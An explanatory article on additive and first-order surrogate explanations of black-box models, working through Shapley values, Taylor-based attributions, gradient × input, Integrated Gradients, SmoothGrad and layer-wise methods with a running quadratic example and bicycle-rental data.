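# Additive and first-order surrogate explanations of black-box models

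## What an additive explanation is

An additive explanation describes a machine-learning model as the sum of a constant and one effect for each of the model's inputs, or *features*. People use these explanations when a model predicts well but is too complex to understand directly. For example, a model might predict how many bicycles are rented in a given hour. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) is a public dataset of hourly rental counts for 2011 and 2012 from Capital Bikeshare, the bicycle hire scheme in Washington, D.C. It also records features of each hour, including the hour of the day, the temperature and the humidity.

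In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict bicycle demand from twelve such features. The network has two layers of 512 units between input and output, with 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights between those two layers alone. It can forecast demand for a Tuesday at five in the afternoon, given the temperature and humidity, but nobody can tell from the weights how much of that forecast comes from the hour and how much from the weather.

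A *black-box model* is a trained model whose outputs people can query but whose workings are too complex to read directly. A *surrogate* is a simpler model that people can read in its place. An *additive explanation* is a surrogate whose output is a constant plus one effect per feature.

### One prediction or the whole model

A *local explanation* concerns a single prediction. Suppose the network forecasts 400 rentals for that Tuesday hour and 190 for an average hour. A local additive explanation might divide the difference of 210 into +150 for the hour of the day, +70 for the temperature and −10 for the humidity. In symbols, for p features,

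f(x) ≈ φ0 + φ1 + φ2 + … + φp

where f(x) is the prediction, φ0 is the starting value (190 here) and each φi is the *attribution* of feature i, a single number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this form its usual definition. They attach an on-off switch zi to every feature, equal to 1 when the feature has its actual value and 0 when it is missing, and write the explanation as φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φp·zp. With all switches on, the sum should come close to the prediction. With all switches off, only φ0 remains.

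A missing feature usually needs a stand-in value. Together, the stand-ins form the *baseline*, the reference input against which the explanation measures the prediction. An explanation has the property of *completeness* if its attributions sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Only some methods guarantee this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: all zeros, the average of the data, examples from the training set, or something that suits the type of input, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. A careless choice can compare the prediction with an unrealistic input. In the bicycle data, the temperature scale runs from 0 at −8 °C to 1 at 39 °C, so an all-zeros baseline stands for midnight at −8 °C with zero humidity, which almost certainly never occurred.

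A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour over its whole input range. Its additive form is

G(x) = h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hp(xp)

where h0 is a constant and each hi is a function of feature i alone. On a plot, hi is a curve, with the values of the feature along the bottom and its contribution to the prediction up the side. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the same work, call this curve a *feature shape* and argue that it is more expressive than an attribution.

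A reader cannot infer the effect of noon or of eight in the morning from an attribution of +150 at five in the afternoon, but the feature shape has a value at every hour. When Tan and colleagues showed people the bicycle network's curve for hour, one person described two commuting peaks, flat demand between them and very little demand overnight.

Some questions are about the shape of the whole curve. Regulators of credit scoring require certain features to push a score in one direction only, and a single attribution cannot settle whether a model complies. In the earlier version, Tan and colleagues checked the curves for 16 features of a credit model. Fifteen ran in the expected direction, but the curve for months since the applicant last opened a credit account rose where it should have fallen. When they varied that feature across its range in the network itself, for every applicant in the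 data, the prediction rose for 70% of them.

Given a feature's shape, its attribution at any value is the height of the curve there. Recovering the shape from local attributions is harder, because a local method computes them separately for each prediction. Two hours with the same temperature can receive different attributions for temperature, depending on the rest of the input. A set of local explanations is therefore not yet a global additive model, even when each one reproduces its own prediction exactly.

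### The term that belongs to no single feature

A *main effect* is the part of a model's output that depends on one feature alone. An *interaction* is a part that depends on several features jointly and cannot be split into separate effects. For example, the hour and the type of day interact if bicycle demand rises steeply at eight in the morning on a working day but hardly at all on a Sunday. In *midr*, a paper on software for building surrogates, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) write a model as the sum of a constant, main effects, effects of pairs of features, effects of triples, and so on. Some authors also call a sum that includes interactions additive, but in the stricter sense an additive explanation contains only the constant and the main effects.

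A function of two features is enough to show the difficulty:

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2² + 3·x1·x2

Suppose we want to explain the output of f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2² + 3·x1·x2 at (1, 2) against the baseline (0, 0). The output is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 at (1, 2) and 0 at the baseline, so there is a difference of 12 to account for. The term 2·x1 contributes 2 and involves only x1, while x2² contributes 4 and involves only x2. The remaining 6 comes from 3·x1·x2, which becomes zero if either feature is set back to zero.

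How much x1 contributes depends on x2. Raising x1 by one unit changes the output by 2 + 3·x2, which is 2 when x2 is 0, 8 when x2 is 2, and −1 when x2 is −1. A single curve for x1 cannot have all of these slopes at the same value of x1.

The table compares f with three candidate explanations, each with φ0 = 0. The two numbers at the top of each explanation's column are the attributions of x1 and x2.

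| Input | f | Main effects only: 2 and 4 | All 6 to x1: 8 and 4 | All 6 to x2: 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| (1, 2) | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Leaving the interaction out gives the right value in three rows but only half the value of the prediction itself. Assigning it to one feature gets the prediction right but gives the wrong value in the row where that feature acts alone. Any other division of the 6 also gets at least one row wrong, because in a sum of separate effects, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 2) must have the same total as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 2). For f, the two totals are 12 and 6.

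So the function has no unique additive explanation, and Tan and colleagues make the same point about models with interactions in general. Methods for building additive explanations differ in how they divide terms like 3·x1·x2. The results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 1), where f is 6, the whole difference of 6 at (1, 2) is attributed to x2, because x1 does not change.

### Fidelity, accuracy and usefulness

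Three standards apply to an explanation, and it can do well on one and badly on another. *Fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the black-box model's outputs. *Accuracy* is how well a model, or an explanation used as a model, predicts the true labels, such as the number of bicycles people actually rented. *Usefulness* is how much the explanation helps people do a stated task.

Researchers usually measure fidelity by the average squared error between the surrogate and the model. Asashiba and colleagues divide that error by the variance of the model's predictions, which gives 0 for a perfect surrogate and 1 for one that always returns the average prediction. The result depends on which inputs are included in the average. If 2·x1 + x2² is the surrogate for the function above, the error is 0 wherever either feature is zero, 6 at (1, 2) and 300 at (10, 10).

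An experiment with artificial data shows the difference between fidelity and accuracy. Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from a known formula that is a sum of one-feature terms. They trained an additive model directly on the labels, and its root mean squared error was 0.02. A neural network with two layers of 512 units, whose architecture does not favor sums, had an error of 0.14. They then trained a second additive model on the network's outputs instead of the labels, a procedure called distillation, and its error against the labels was 0.12.

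The model with the error of 0.02 is by far the best predictor of the three, but it is a poor explanation of the network because it is so close to the truth that it must differ from the network by at least 0.12. In the earlier version of the experiment, where the network's error was also 0.14, the distilled explanation differed from the network by only 0.08. Its curves missed some of the sharper turns in the true formula. Since an additive model can learn those turns, Tan and colleagues attributed the misses to the network, so an explanation of what the network has learned should show them.

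Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the standard example of a useful explanation in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. A local explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the main reasons for it. "Posting" has nothing to do with either subject, but it occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader with ordinary knowledge of the topic can see from the explanation that the classifier will do worse on text from elsewhere, which the test accuracy did not indicate.

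Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an additive model is not always interpretable. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no reader can take in the reasons for it, even with every weight shown. Such an explanation could have excellent fidelity and still be of little use.

### Explaining a model afterwards or training an additive one

The additive form is older than the practice of explaining black boxes with it. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from linear regression, in which each extra degree of temperature would add the same fixed amount to the expected number of rentals. They replaced the fixed amounts with smooth curves:

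expected outcome = s0 + s1(X1) + … + sp(Xp)

A smoothing procedure estimates each curve from the data, for instance by averaging the outcome over neighbouring values of the feature. Every curve must also average zero. Without that rule, one could add 5 to the curve for temperature and subtract 5 from the curve for humidity without changing any prediction. With the rule, s0 is the average outcome, and each curve shows departures from that average.

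For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. Additive explanations of classifiers often sum to the log-odds too. An attribution of 0.5 then adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which changes the probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

A generalized additive model needs no separate explanation because its curves are the model. A surrogate's curves can look identical when plotted, but the black box still makes the predictions, and anything the curves fail to capture still affects those predictions. However, training an additive model means giving up interactions from the start, and it doesn't help someone who must examine a model that another organisation has already built.

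Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to meet that second need. It fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one input. The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only those outputs, not the model's internals. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods, some from work on neural networks and some from game theory, all produce explanations of the form φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φp·zp. They proposed choosing the coefficients using Shapley values, a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint payoff among players.

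Bordt (2022) showed in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values recover the generalized additive model when the black box has no interactions. Without its third term, the function is 2·x1 + x2², and the attributions at (1, 2) against the baseline (0, 0) are 2 and 4, the amounts each curve rises from its baseline value.

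## How a first-order Taylor approximation becomes a sum of feature effects

If the output of a model f changes smoothly with its inputs, its slopes at a single point are enough to build an additive explanation. With one feature, the slope at a point a is the rate at which the output changes there. The straight line through (a, f(a)) with that slope is the *first-order Taylor approximation* of f at a. It usually becomes less accurate as the input moves away from a.

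With several features there is one slope for each, the *partial derivative*, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves. The list of all the slopes is the *gradient*. Write gi(a) for the slope of feature i at the point a. Then, for an input x,

f(x) ≈ f(a) + g1(a)·(x1 − a1) + … + gp(a)·(xp − ap)

Textbooks usually write the first-order Taylor approximation as f(a) plus the dot product of the gradient at a and the displacement x − a. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it has one term per feature, and the approximation is already in additive form. The constant φ0 is f(a), and the attribution φi is the slope of f with respect to feature i times the change in that feature, xi − ai.

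### Slopes at the baseline or slopes at the input

An explanation compares an input x with a baseline b, and either can serve as the point a. Expanding about the baseline gives

f(x) ≈ f(b) + g1(b)·(x1 − b1) + … + gp(b)·(xp − bp)

The alternative is to expand about the input and use the approximation to estimate the output at the baseline:

f(b) ≈ f(x) + g1(x)·(b1 − x1) + … + gp(x)·(bp − xp)

Moving the sum to the other side reverses the sign of every displacement:

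f(x) ≈ f(b) + g1(x)·(x1 − b1) + … + gp(x)·(xp − bp)

The two results differ only in where the slopes are evaluated. When the baseline is all zeros, expanding about the input makes each attribution the slope times the feature's value, a method known as *gradient × input*. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this method needs only one forward and one backward pass through a neural network to compute the attributions of all features, whereas changing the features one at a time needs a new forward pass for each.

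Both expansions have been used to explain image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) approximates the classifier's score by a linear function around the input image and ranks the pixels by the size of their slopes. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) instead expands about a baseline at which the score is zero, called a *root point*. If the classifier has recognised a building, a suitable root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Since f(b) is then zero, the attributions divide up the whole score. However, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the approximation is valid only if the root point lies in a small neighbourhood of the input, and that the search for such a point may fail.

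### Two answers for one prediction

For the function f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2² + 3·x1·x2, the slope for x1 is 2 + 3·x2 and the slope for x2 is 2·x2 + 3·x1. The table explains the output at (1, 2) relative to the baseline (0, 0), where f is 0.

| Slopes taken at | Slopes | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Sum | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the baseline (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 2 | 12 |
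| the input (1, 2) | 8 and 7 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 22 | 12 |

The sum that uses slopes at the baseline is 10 too low because x2² and 3·x1·x2 are both flat there, so it misses the 4 and 6 they add to the output. The sum that uses slopes at the input is 10 too high. At the input, x2² has a slope of 4, which gives 4 × 2 = 8, twice the 4 that this term adds. The interaction has a slope of 6 for x1 and 3 for x2, which gives 6 × 1 = 6 for x1 and 3 × 2 = 6 for x2. Gradient × input therefore counts the interaction in full for each feature, a total of 12, when it adds only 6 to the output.

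The errors come from both the interaction and the x2² term. The x2² term is a pure main effect, which a feature shape could represent exactly, but a first-order approximation allows only a straight line for each feature.

The next term of the Taylor series accounts for both errors. For two features and displacements d1 and d2, this second-order term is

½ · (c11·d1² + 2·c12·d1·d2 + c22·d2²)

where c11 and c22 say how fast each feature's slope changes as that feature moves, and c12 says how fast the slope of one feature changes as the other moves. For f these numbers are 0, 2 and 3 respectively. With displacements of 1 and 2, the term is ½ · (0 + 12 + 8) = 10. Going from the baseline to the input, 0 + 2 + 10 gives the true output of 12. Going from the input back to the baseline, the displacements are −1 and −2, but their squares and their product are the same, so the term is again 10, and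 12 − 22 + 10 gives the true 0. Nothing remains after that, because f contains no term of higher degree than two.

Attributions can be wrong even when their sum is correct. At (1, −3) the output is 2 + 9 − 9 = 2. The slopes at the baseline give effects of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the slopes at the input give −7 and 9. Both pairs add up to 2 because the errors on x2² and on the interaction cancel, but the two pairs differ in which feature matters more and in the sign of x1's effect.

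### How large the error can be

The *remainder* is the difference between the model and its Taylor approximation. For a model whose slopes change smoothly, it has the form of the second-order term, with the c's taken at some point on the straight line between a and x. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start their analysis of attribution methods from this form. It leads to the standard bound

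|remainder| ≤ ½ · M · (distance from a to x)²

where M is the greatest curvature of the model, in any direction, along that line. For a linear model M is zero. For the running example it is 1 + √10, or about 4.16, everywhere. The squared distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is 5, so the bound is about 10.4, just above the actual error of 10.

Because the distance is squared, an approximation that is very good near a can quickly become useless farther away. The next table uses the slopes at (0, 0) for inputs increasingly far from that point in a fixed direction.

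| Input | Distance | f | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| (2, 4) | 4.47 | 44 | 4 | 40 |

The approximation is most reliable when the inputs being compared differ only slightly. This is awkward for explanations, since people usually want to compare a prediction with the one for a clearly different input, such as an average hour or an image without the building.

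The same issue arises with language models. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) apply a first-order expansion to the log probability that a model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word). They estimate the difference in log probability between two prompts with the same meaning as the gradient times the distance between the model's internal representations of the prompts. They drop the remainder because the prompts are close in meaning. But the remainder depends on the distance between the representations, which they found grew in Llama3.2-3B from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The estimate may still be useful in the late layers, but the prompts' closeness in meaning does not guarantee that.

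Taimeskhanov and Garreau also use the remainder to compare attribution methods. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness, gives zero to features the model ignores, and explains a weighted sum of models by the same weighted sum of their explanations, then its attributions equal slope times displacement plus the method's attributions for the remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1, and small changes in the model cause proportionately small changes in the attributions, that last term is at most a constant times the number of features times M. The choice among such methods therefore hardly matters for a nearly linear model with few features, but the bound permits large disagreements on an image with thousands of pixels.

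### Models for which the sum is exact

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so both expansions are exact for any input and baseline. Gradient × input is also exact for a large family of neural networks that are far from linear.

Most image networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit receives a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant, the *bias*. Suppose that all the biases are zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number k then multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by k. The ReLU units pass the factor on, and so does every later layer. The proof takes two lines, with the second differentiating both sides of the first with respect to k:

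f(k·x) = k·f(x)

x1·g1(k·x) + … + xp·gp(k·x) = f(x)

At k = 1 the left side is the sum of gradient × input, so the attributions add up to the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove the result this way in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The output at the all-zeros baseline is 0, so completeness holds. The argument fails only where an input is exactly at the kink of a unit, because the slope does not exist there.

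Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, treat the more general case where multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k raised to some exponent. The same derivation then makes the gradient × input attributions sum to that exponent times the prediction. In the running example, doubling the input doubles 2·x1 but quadruples x2² and 3·x1·x2, so gradient × input counts the 2 from the first term once and the 10 from the other two terms twice, which gives 22.

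Hesse and colleagues recommend building networks without biases for this reason, and found that removing them reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two domains. In such a network, gradient × input also gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients, a more computationally intensive method that averages slopes along a path from the baseline.

In a ReLU network with biases, the input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function plus a constant. Gradient × input recovers the linear part and omits the constant. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) explains that this constant changes only when the input crosses into another region. The constant can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret show that it equals the sum, over all the biases in the network, of each bias times the slope of the output with respect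 to it. They include the constants produced by normalising a layer's activations, and observe that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

Their own method, FullGrad, restores completeness by adding these bias terms to the explanation, but this attributes part of the prediction to the network's internal units. In practice, FullGrad falls somewhat short of completeness. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the implementation leaves out the biases of fully connected layers and rescales the rest to the size of the image.

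Slope times displacement is also exact, with or without biases, when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, because the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. When they lie in different regions, the curvature bound does not limit the error. A ReLU network has zero curvature inside every region but changes slope abruptly at the borders, so someone who measured M at typical points would get 0 and might wrongly conclude that there was no error.

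### Where slopes mislead

Some models respond to a feature up to a point and then level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the feature is responsible for the entire output of 1, but the slope there is 0, so gradient × input assigns it 0. A first-order expansion about the baseline x = 0, where the slope is 1, assigns it 1 × 2 = 2, twice the actual output.

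This *saturation* is common in classifiers, whose probabilities flatten out near 0% and 100%. Suppose the log-odds equal a single feature x. The probability is 50% at x = 0 and 99.3% at x = 5. The slope of the probability at x = 5 is only 0.0066, so gradient × input attributes 3.3 percentage points of the 49.3-point rise to the feature. Applying gradient × input to the log-odds instead gives 5, which is exactly how much they rise. This avoids the saturation caused by the final conversion to probabilities, but not any saturation inside the model.

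Decision trees and ensembles of them are an extreme case. A tree might predict 300 rentals above 15 °C and 100 below. Its slope is zero at every temperature except 15 °C, where it is undefined. An explanation based on exact slopes would give temperature no effect, even if temperature were the only feature the tree used.

In other models, the slopes change too rapidly to be informative. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the running example changes the output by at most 0.01, but it can change the slope for x1 by up to 10 in either direction. Near (1, 2), the attribution of x1 would then swing between about −2 and 18 instead of staying close to 8.

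Gradient × input attributions can change abruptly while the prediction barely changes. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates this with max(x1, x2), which a small ReLU network without biases can compute exactly. At (3, 2.99), gradient × input attributes 3 to x1 and 0 to x2, but at (3, 3.01) it attributes 0 to x1 and 3.01 to x2. The attributions sum to the prediction at both points. The paper also reports strong variations in the explanations of a network trained on handwritten digits, although the network's output varied relatively little.

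### Sensitivity and contribution

The slope measures *sensitivity*, or how much the output would change if the feature changed a little from its present value. Multiplying the slope by the feature's displacement from the baseline estimates the feature's *contribution*, or how much of the output's difference from its baseline value is due to that feature.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with another euro to invest should put it in the second. If the investor has already put €10,000 into the first and €500 into the second, their contributions are €10,500 and €5,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. The sensitivities and contributions rank the investments differently, but both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the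 sensitivities *local* attributions and the contributions *global* ones, but both describe a single prediction, so both are local explanations in the sense used here.

Slopes and contributions also differ in their units. In the bicycle data, the slope for temperature would be in rentals per degree and the slope for humidity in rentals per percentage point, so comparing their sizes is a poor guide to which feature matters more. Contributions are all in rentals, so they can be added. Ranking pixels by slope is less of a problem, partly because pixels share a common scale. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* interprets the largest slopes as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) cautions that such an analysis explains the variation of the function and not its value.

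Contributions, unlike slopes, depend on the baseline. Gradient × input uses a baseline of zero, so the hour always contributes nothing to a forecast for midnight (hour 0), however low demand is then.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that for piecewise-linear models in general, a list of attributions with one number per feature cannot both depend only on the linear function that applies around the input, as slopes do, and contain enough information to recover the output. A linear function of p features has p slopes and a constant, which makes p + 1 numbers, but the list has only p.

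### Estimating slopes from outputs alone

Backpropagation requires a differentiable model and access to its internals. *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) uses only the model's outputs. It moves one feature up and down by a small step h and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. In the running example at (1, 2), with h = 0.1, moving x1 gives outputs of 12.8 and 11.2, so the slope is 1.6 / 0.2 = 8. Moving x2 gives 12.71 and 11.31, so the slope is 1.4 / 0.2 = 7. Both slopes are exact, and would be for any h, because f has no terms above degree two. For other functions, the error grows roughly with the square of h.

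A very small step causes a different problem, because the two outputs become so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference. T-Explainer searches for a step between these extremes, starting from the smallest distance between any two examples in the data. It looks for the step at which the estimated slopes best predict f(x) from the output at a nearby point. It uses no random sampling, so repeated runs on the same input give identical attributions, unlike with LIME.

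For a tree, a step wide enough to cross a threshold gives a nonzero slope, but the slope then depends on the size of the step. For the tree that predicts 300 rentals above 15 °C and 100 below, the estimated slope at 16 °C is 0 with a step of 0.5 °C, 50 rentals per degree with a step of 2 °C, and 20 with a step of 5 °C. Ortigossa and colleagues obtained fairly stable explanations of tree ensembles on artificial data, but they acknowledge that the method does not yet fully support such models. For categories coded as 0 or 1, they add small perturbations to the codes and retrain a copy of the model on them. The explanation then describes the copy, which may differ from the original.

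The formula Ortigossa and colleagues give does not produce attributions that approximately sum to the prediction, although they present it as an additive explanation that does. It sets φ0 to the average prediction over the training data and each φi to the slope, without multiplying the slope by the displacement. The error is visible even in a linear model, for which a first-order Taylor sum should be exact. If f(x) = 2x and the average input is 5, the average prediction is 10. At x = 10 the prediction is 20, but the average prediction plus the attribution is 10 + 2 = 12.

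They also write the formula as a function of the displacement from x and state that its error shrinks with the square of that displacement. That would be true if the constant were f(x). With the average as the constant, the formula returns 10 at zero displacement instead of 20.

The T-Explainer paper's own measurements leave the question open. They show how often the explanation of a three-layer network came within 0.1 of the predicted probability, a generous tolerance for a number between 0 and 1. T-Explainer did so for 55.7% of predictions on a dataset with four features and 49.4% on one with twenty, the best results of the six methods compared. The comparison also looks doubtful, because Integrated Gradients scored only 47.7% and 16.6% although it satisfies completeness by design. Its scores were most likely low because the test added the method's attributions to a constant that did not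 match the method's baseline.

A simple repair is to use the prediction at a baseline as the constant and multiply each slope by the displacement from that baseline. In the linear example, with the average input as the baseline, this gives 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. In the running example, with the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2) as the data, the average prediction is 4.5. The original formula therefore gives 4.5 + 8 + 7 = 19.5 at (1, 2), where f is 12. At the average input, (0.5, 1), f is 3.5, so the repaired formula gives 3.5 + 8 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 = 14.5. The remaining error of 2.5 equals the second-order term for that displacement.

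## Reducing the error of the first-order approximation

A first-order sum uses the slopes at one end of the line between the baseline and the input, although the slopes usually change along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced Integrated Gradients, which uses the average slope along the whole line instead:

φi = (xi − bi) × (average of gi over the straight line from b to x)

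In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) consists of the points (t, 2t) for t from 0 to 1. The slope for x1 is 2 + 3·2t = 2 + 6t, which averages 5. The slope for x2 is 2·2t + 3·t = 7t, which averages 3.5. The attributions are therefore 5 × 1 = 5 for x1 and 3.5 × 2 = 7 for x2, and they sum to the true output of 12.

Each attribution is halfway between the two first-order estimates, which were 2 and 8 for x1 and 0 and 14 for x2. The slopes of a quadratic function change at a constant rate along a line, so their average over the line equals the average of their values at the two ends. The shortfall of 10 from using slopes at the baseline therefore cancels the excess of 10 from using slopes at the input. Most models are not quadratic, and for them the average requires slopes at many points between the baseline and the input.

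### Why the attributions sum to the prediction difference

Let F(t) = f(b + t·(x − b)) be the model's output along the line, so that F(0) is the baseline prediction and F(1) is the prediction. Moving along the line changes every feature in proportion to its displacement, so the chain rule gives

F′(t) = g1·(x1 − b1) + … + gp·(xp − bp)

with all slopes taken at the point b + t·(x − b). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average of F′ between 0 and 1 equals F(1) − F(0), which is f(x) − f(b). Averaging the right-hand side term by term gives the attributions of Integrated Gradients, so their sum is f(x) − f(b) too. In the running example F′(t) is 2 + 20t, which averages 12.

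A computer can only average over a finite number of points, and each one requires another forward and backward pass. In the running example, ten points at the starts of ten equal segments give 4.7 and 6.3, a total of 11, while ten points at the middles of the segments give exactly 5 and 7, a total of 12. A gap between the sum and the prediction difference is therefore a sign that the points are too few or badly placed.

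Integrated Gradients corrects some of the errors described in the previous section. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards, the slope between 0 and 2 is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. The attribution is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the actual change in output. The ripple 0.01·sin(1000·x1) changes the attribution of x1 by at most 0.01 instead of 10, if the gradient is sampled at points close enough together to follow the ripple.

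Averaging the slope along a line from the baseline leaves some errors in place. For max(x1, x2) at (3, 2.99), x1 is the larger feature everywhere on the line from (0, 0), so it still receives 3 and x2 still receives 0. At (3, 3.01) the attributions switch, and x2 receives 3.01 while x1 receives 0. Temperature still receives 0 in the decision tree for rentals, because the tree's output changes in jumps, which leave no slope to average. The proof of completeness therefore does not cover trees.

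The same proof works for any path made of smooth pieces, so completeness is no reason to prefer a straight line. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives for images and other inputs, including paths through increasingly blurred copies of a picture and paths defined by a generative model. The choice of path changes the attributions even in the running example, where raising x1 first and then x2 gives 2 and 10, while the opposite order gives 8 and 4.

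A related method, Expected Gradients, averages the attributions over several baselines. At (1, 2), the attributions are 5 and 7 with the baseline (0, 0), and 0 and 6 with the baseline (1, 1). Their averages, 2.5 and 6.5, sum to 9, which is the prediction of 12 minus the average baseline prediction of 3.

### Averaging over noise around the input

SmoothGrad also averages slopes, but it takes them near the input, at many copies of the input with random noise added. The averages are the slopes of a blurred version of the model. With Gaussian noise, they also equal the coefficients of a linear surrogate fitted to the noisy copies, as the next section explains.

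This does nothing for the running example. If the noise moves the input from (1, 2) to (1 + e1, 2 + e2), the slopes become

2 + 3·(2 + e2) = 8 + 3·e2

2·(2 + e2) + 3·(1 + e1) = 7 + 2·e2 + 3·e1

The noise averages zero, so the slopes still average 8 and 7. For example, they are 9.5 and 9.5 at (1.5, 2.5), and 6.5 and 4.5 at (0.5, 1.5), which give those averages. Multiplying the averages by the displacements still gives 8 and 14, which total 10 too much. Averaging over the noise leaves the error unchanged for any function with no terms above degree two, because its slopes are linear in the features.

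SmoothGrad helps when the slopes fluctuate over short distances. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in x1 spans several waves of the ripple 0.01·sin(1000·x1), so the steep rises and falls cancel in the average. But this cancellation requires many samples. With 50 noisy copies, the slope for x1 would typically be off by about 1, and with 5,000 by about 0.1.

SmoothGrad also makes the slopes of max(x1, x2) change gradually near x1 = x2 instead of jumping. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in both features, the average slopes are about 0.53 and 0.47 at (3, 2.99) and about 0.47 and 0.53 at (3, 3.01). Small noise does not fix saturation, because if the output is flat from x = 1 onward, the slopes sampled around x = 2 are all zero. SmoothGrad makes sensitivities more stable, but it does not ensure that contributions add up.

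### Passing attributions back layer by layer

Layer-wise methods divide the network's output among the units of the layer below, then divide each unit's share again, until they reach the input features. They differ in how they divide a single unit's share. For example, if a ReLU unit computes 3·a − b with a = 2 and b = 1, the inputs contribute 6 and −1, and the output is 5.

The basic version of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output in proportion to these contributions, which gives 6 to a and −1 to b. The usual rule for *deep Taylor decomposition* counts only positive contributions, so it gives the whole 5 to a and nothing to b. *DeepLIFT* divides the change in output from a baseline. If the baseline is a = 1 and b = 0, where the unit outputs 3, the output has risen by 2. DeepLIFT assigns 3 of this to a and −1 to b because their contributions have changed by those amounts.

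*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that basic LRP gives the same attributions as gradient × input in ReLU networks, so it does not reduce the error of the first-order approximation there. The paper also criticises the deep Taylor rule because it can credit features with positive contributions for interactions among features with negative contributions.

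DeepLIFT's main rule, called Rescale, satisfies completeness because the shares at every unit add up to the amount that unit had to distribute, so none of it is lost on the way to the inputs. The rule needs the activations for the baseline and the input and one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that its attributions approach those of Integrated Gradients when the steps between baseline and input are small. For larger steps the two can differ, because DeepLIFT replaces the changing slope of each unit with a single ratio.

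### How methods share out the higher-order terms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that if a method is complete and meets the two other conditions of their theorem in the previous section, it must give all of a one-feature term to that feature. In the running example, x1 must receive the 2 from 2·x1, and x2 must receive the 4 from x2². Such methods can differ only in how they divide the 6 from 3·x1·x2.

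Deng and colleagues extend this way of comparing methods to models with terms of every order. They expand the model in a full Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by the features they contain. A term with one feature is an independent effect of that feature, and a term with several is a *Taylor interaction*. They then write each attribution as a weighted sum of these effects, so each method can be described by its weights.

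The product x1·x2² shows how the weights can differ. At (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), it equals 4. At a point (t, 2t) on the line between them, the slope for x1 is x2² = 4t² and the slope for x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 4t². Both slopes average 4/3 along the line, and multiplying by the displacements of 1 and 2 gives 4/3 to x1 and 8/3 to x2. Integrated Gradients always divides such a term in proportion to the exponents, here one to two, while Shapley values divide it equally.

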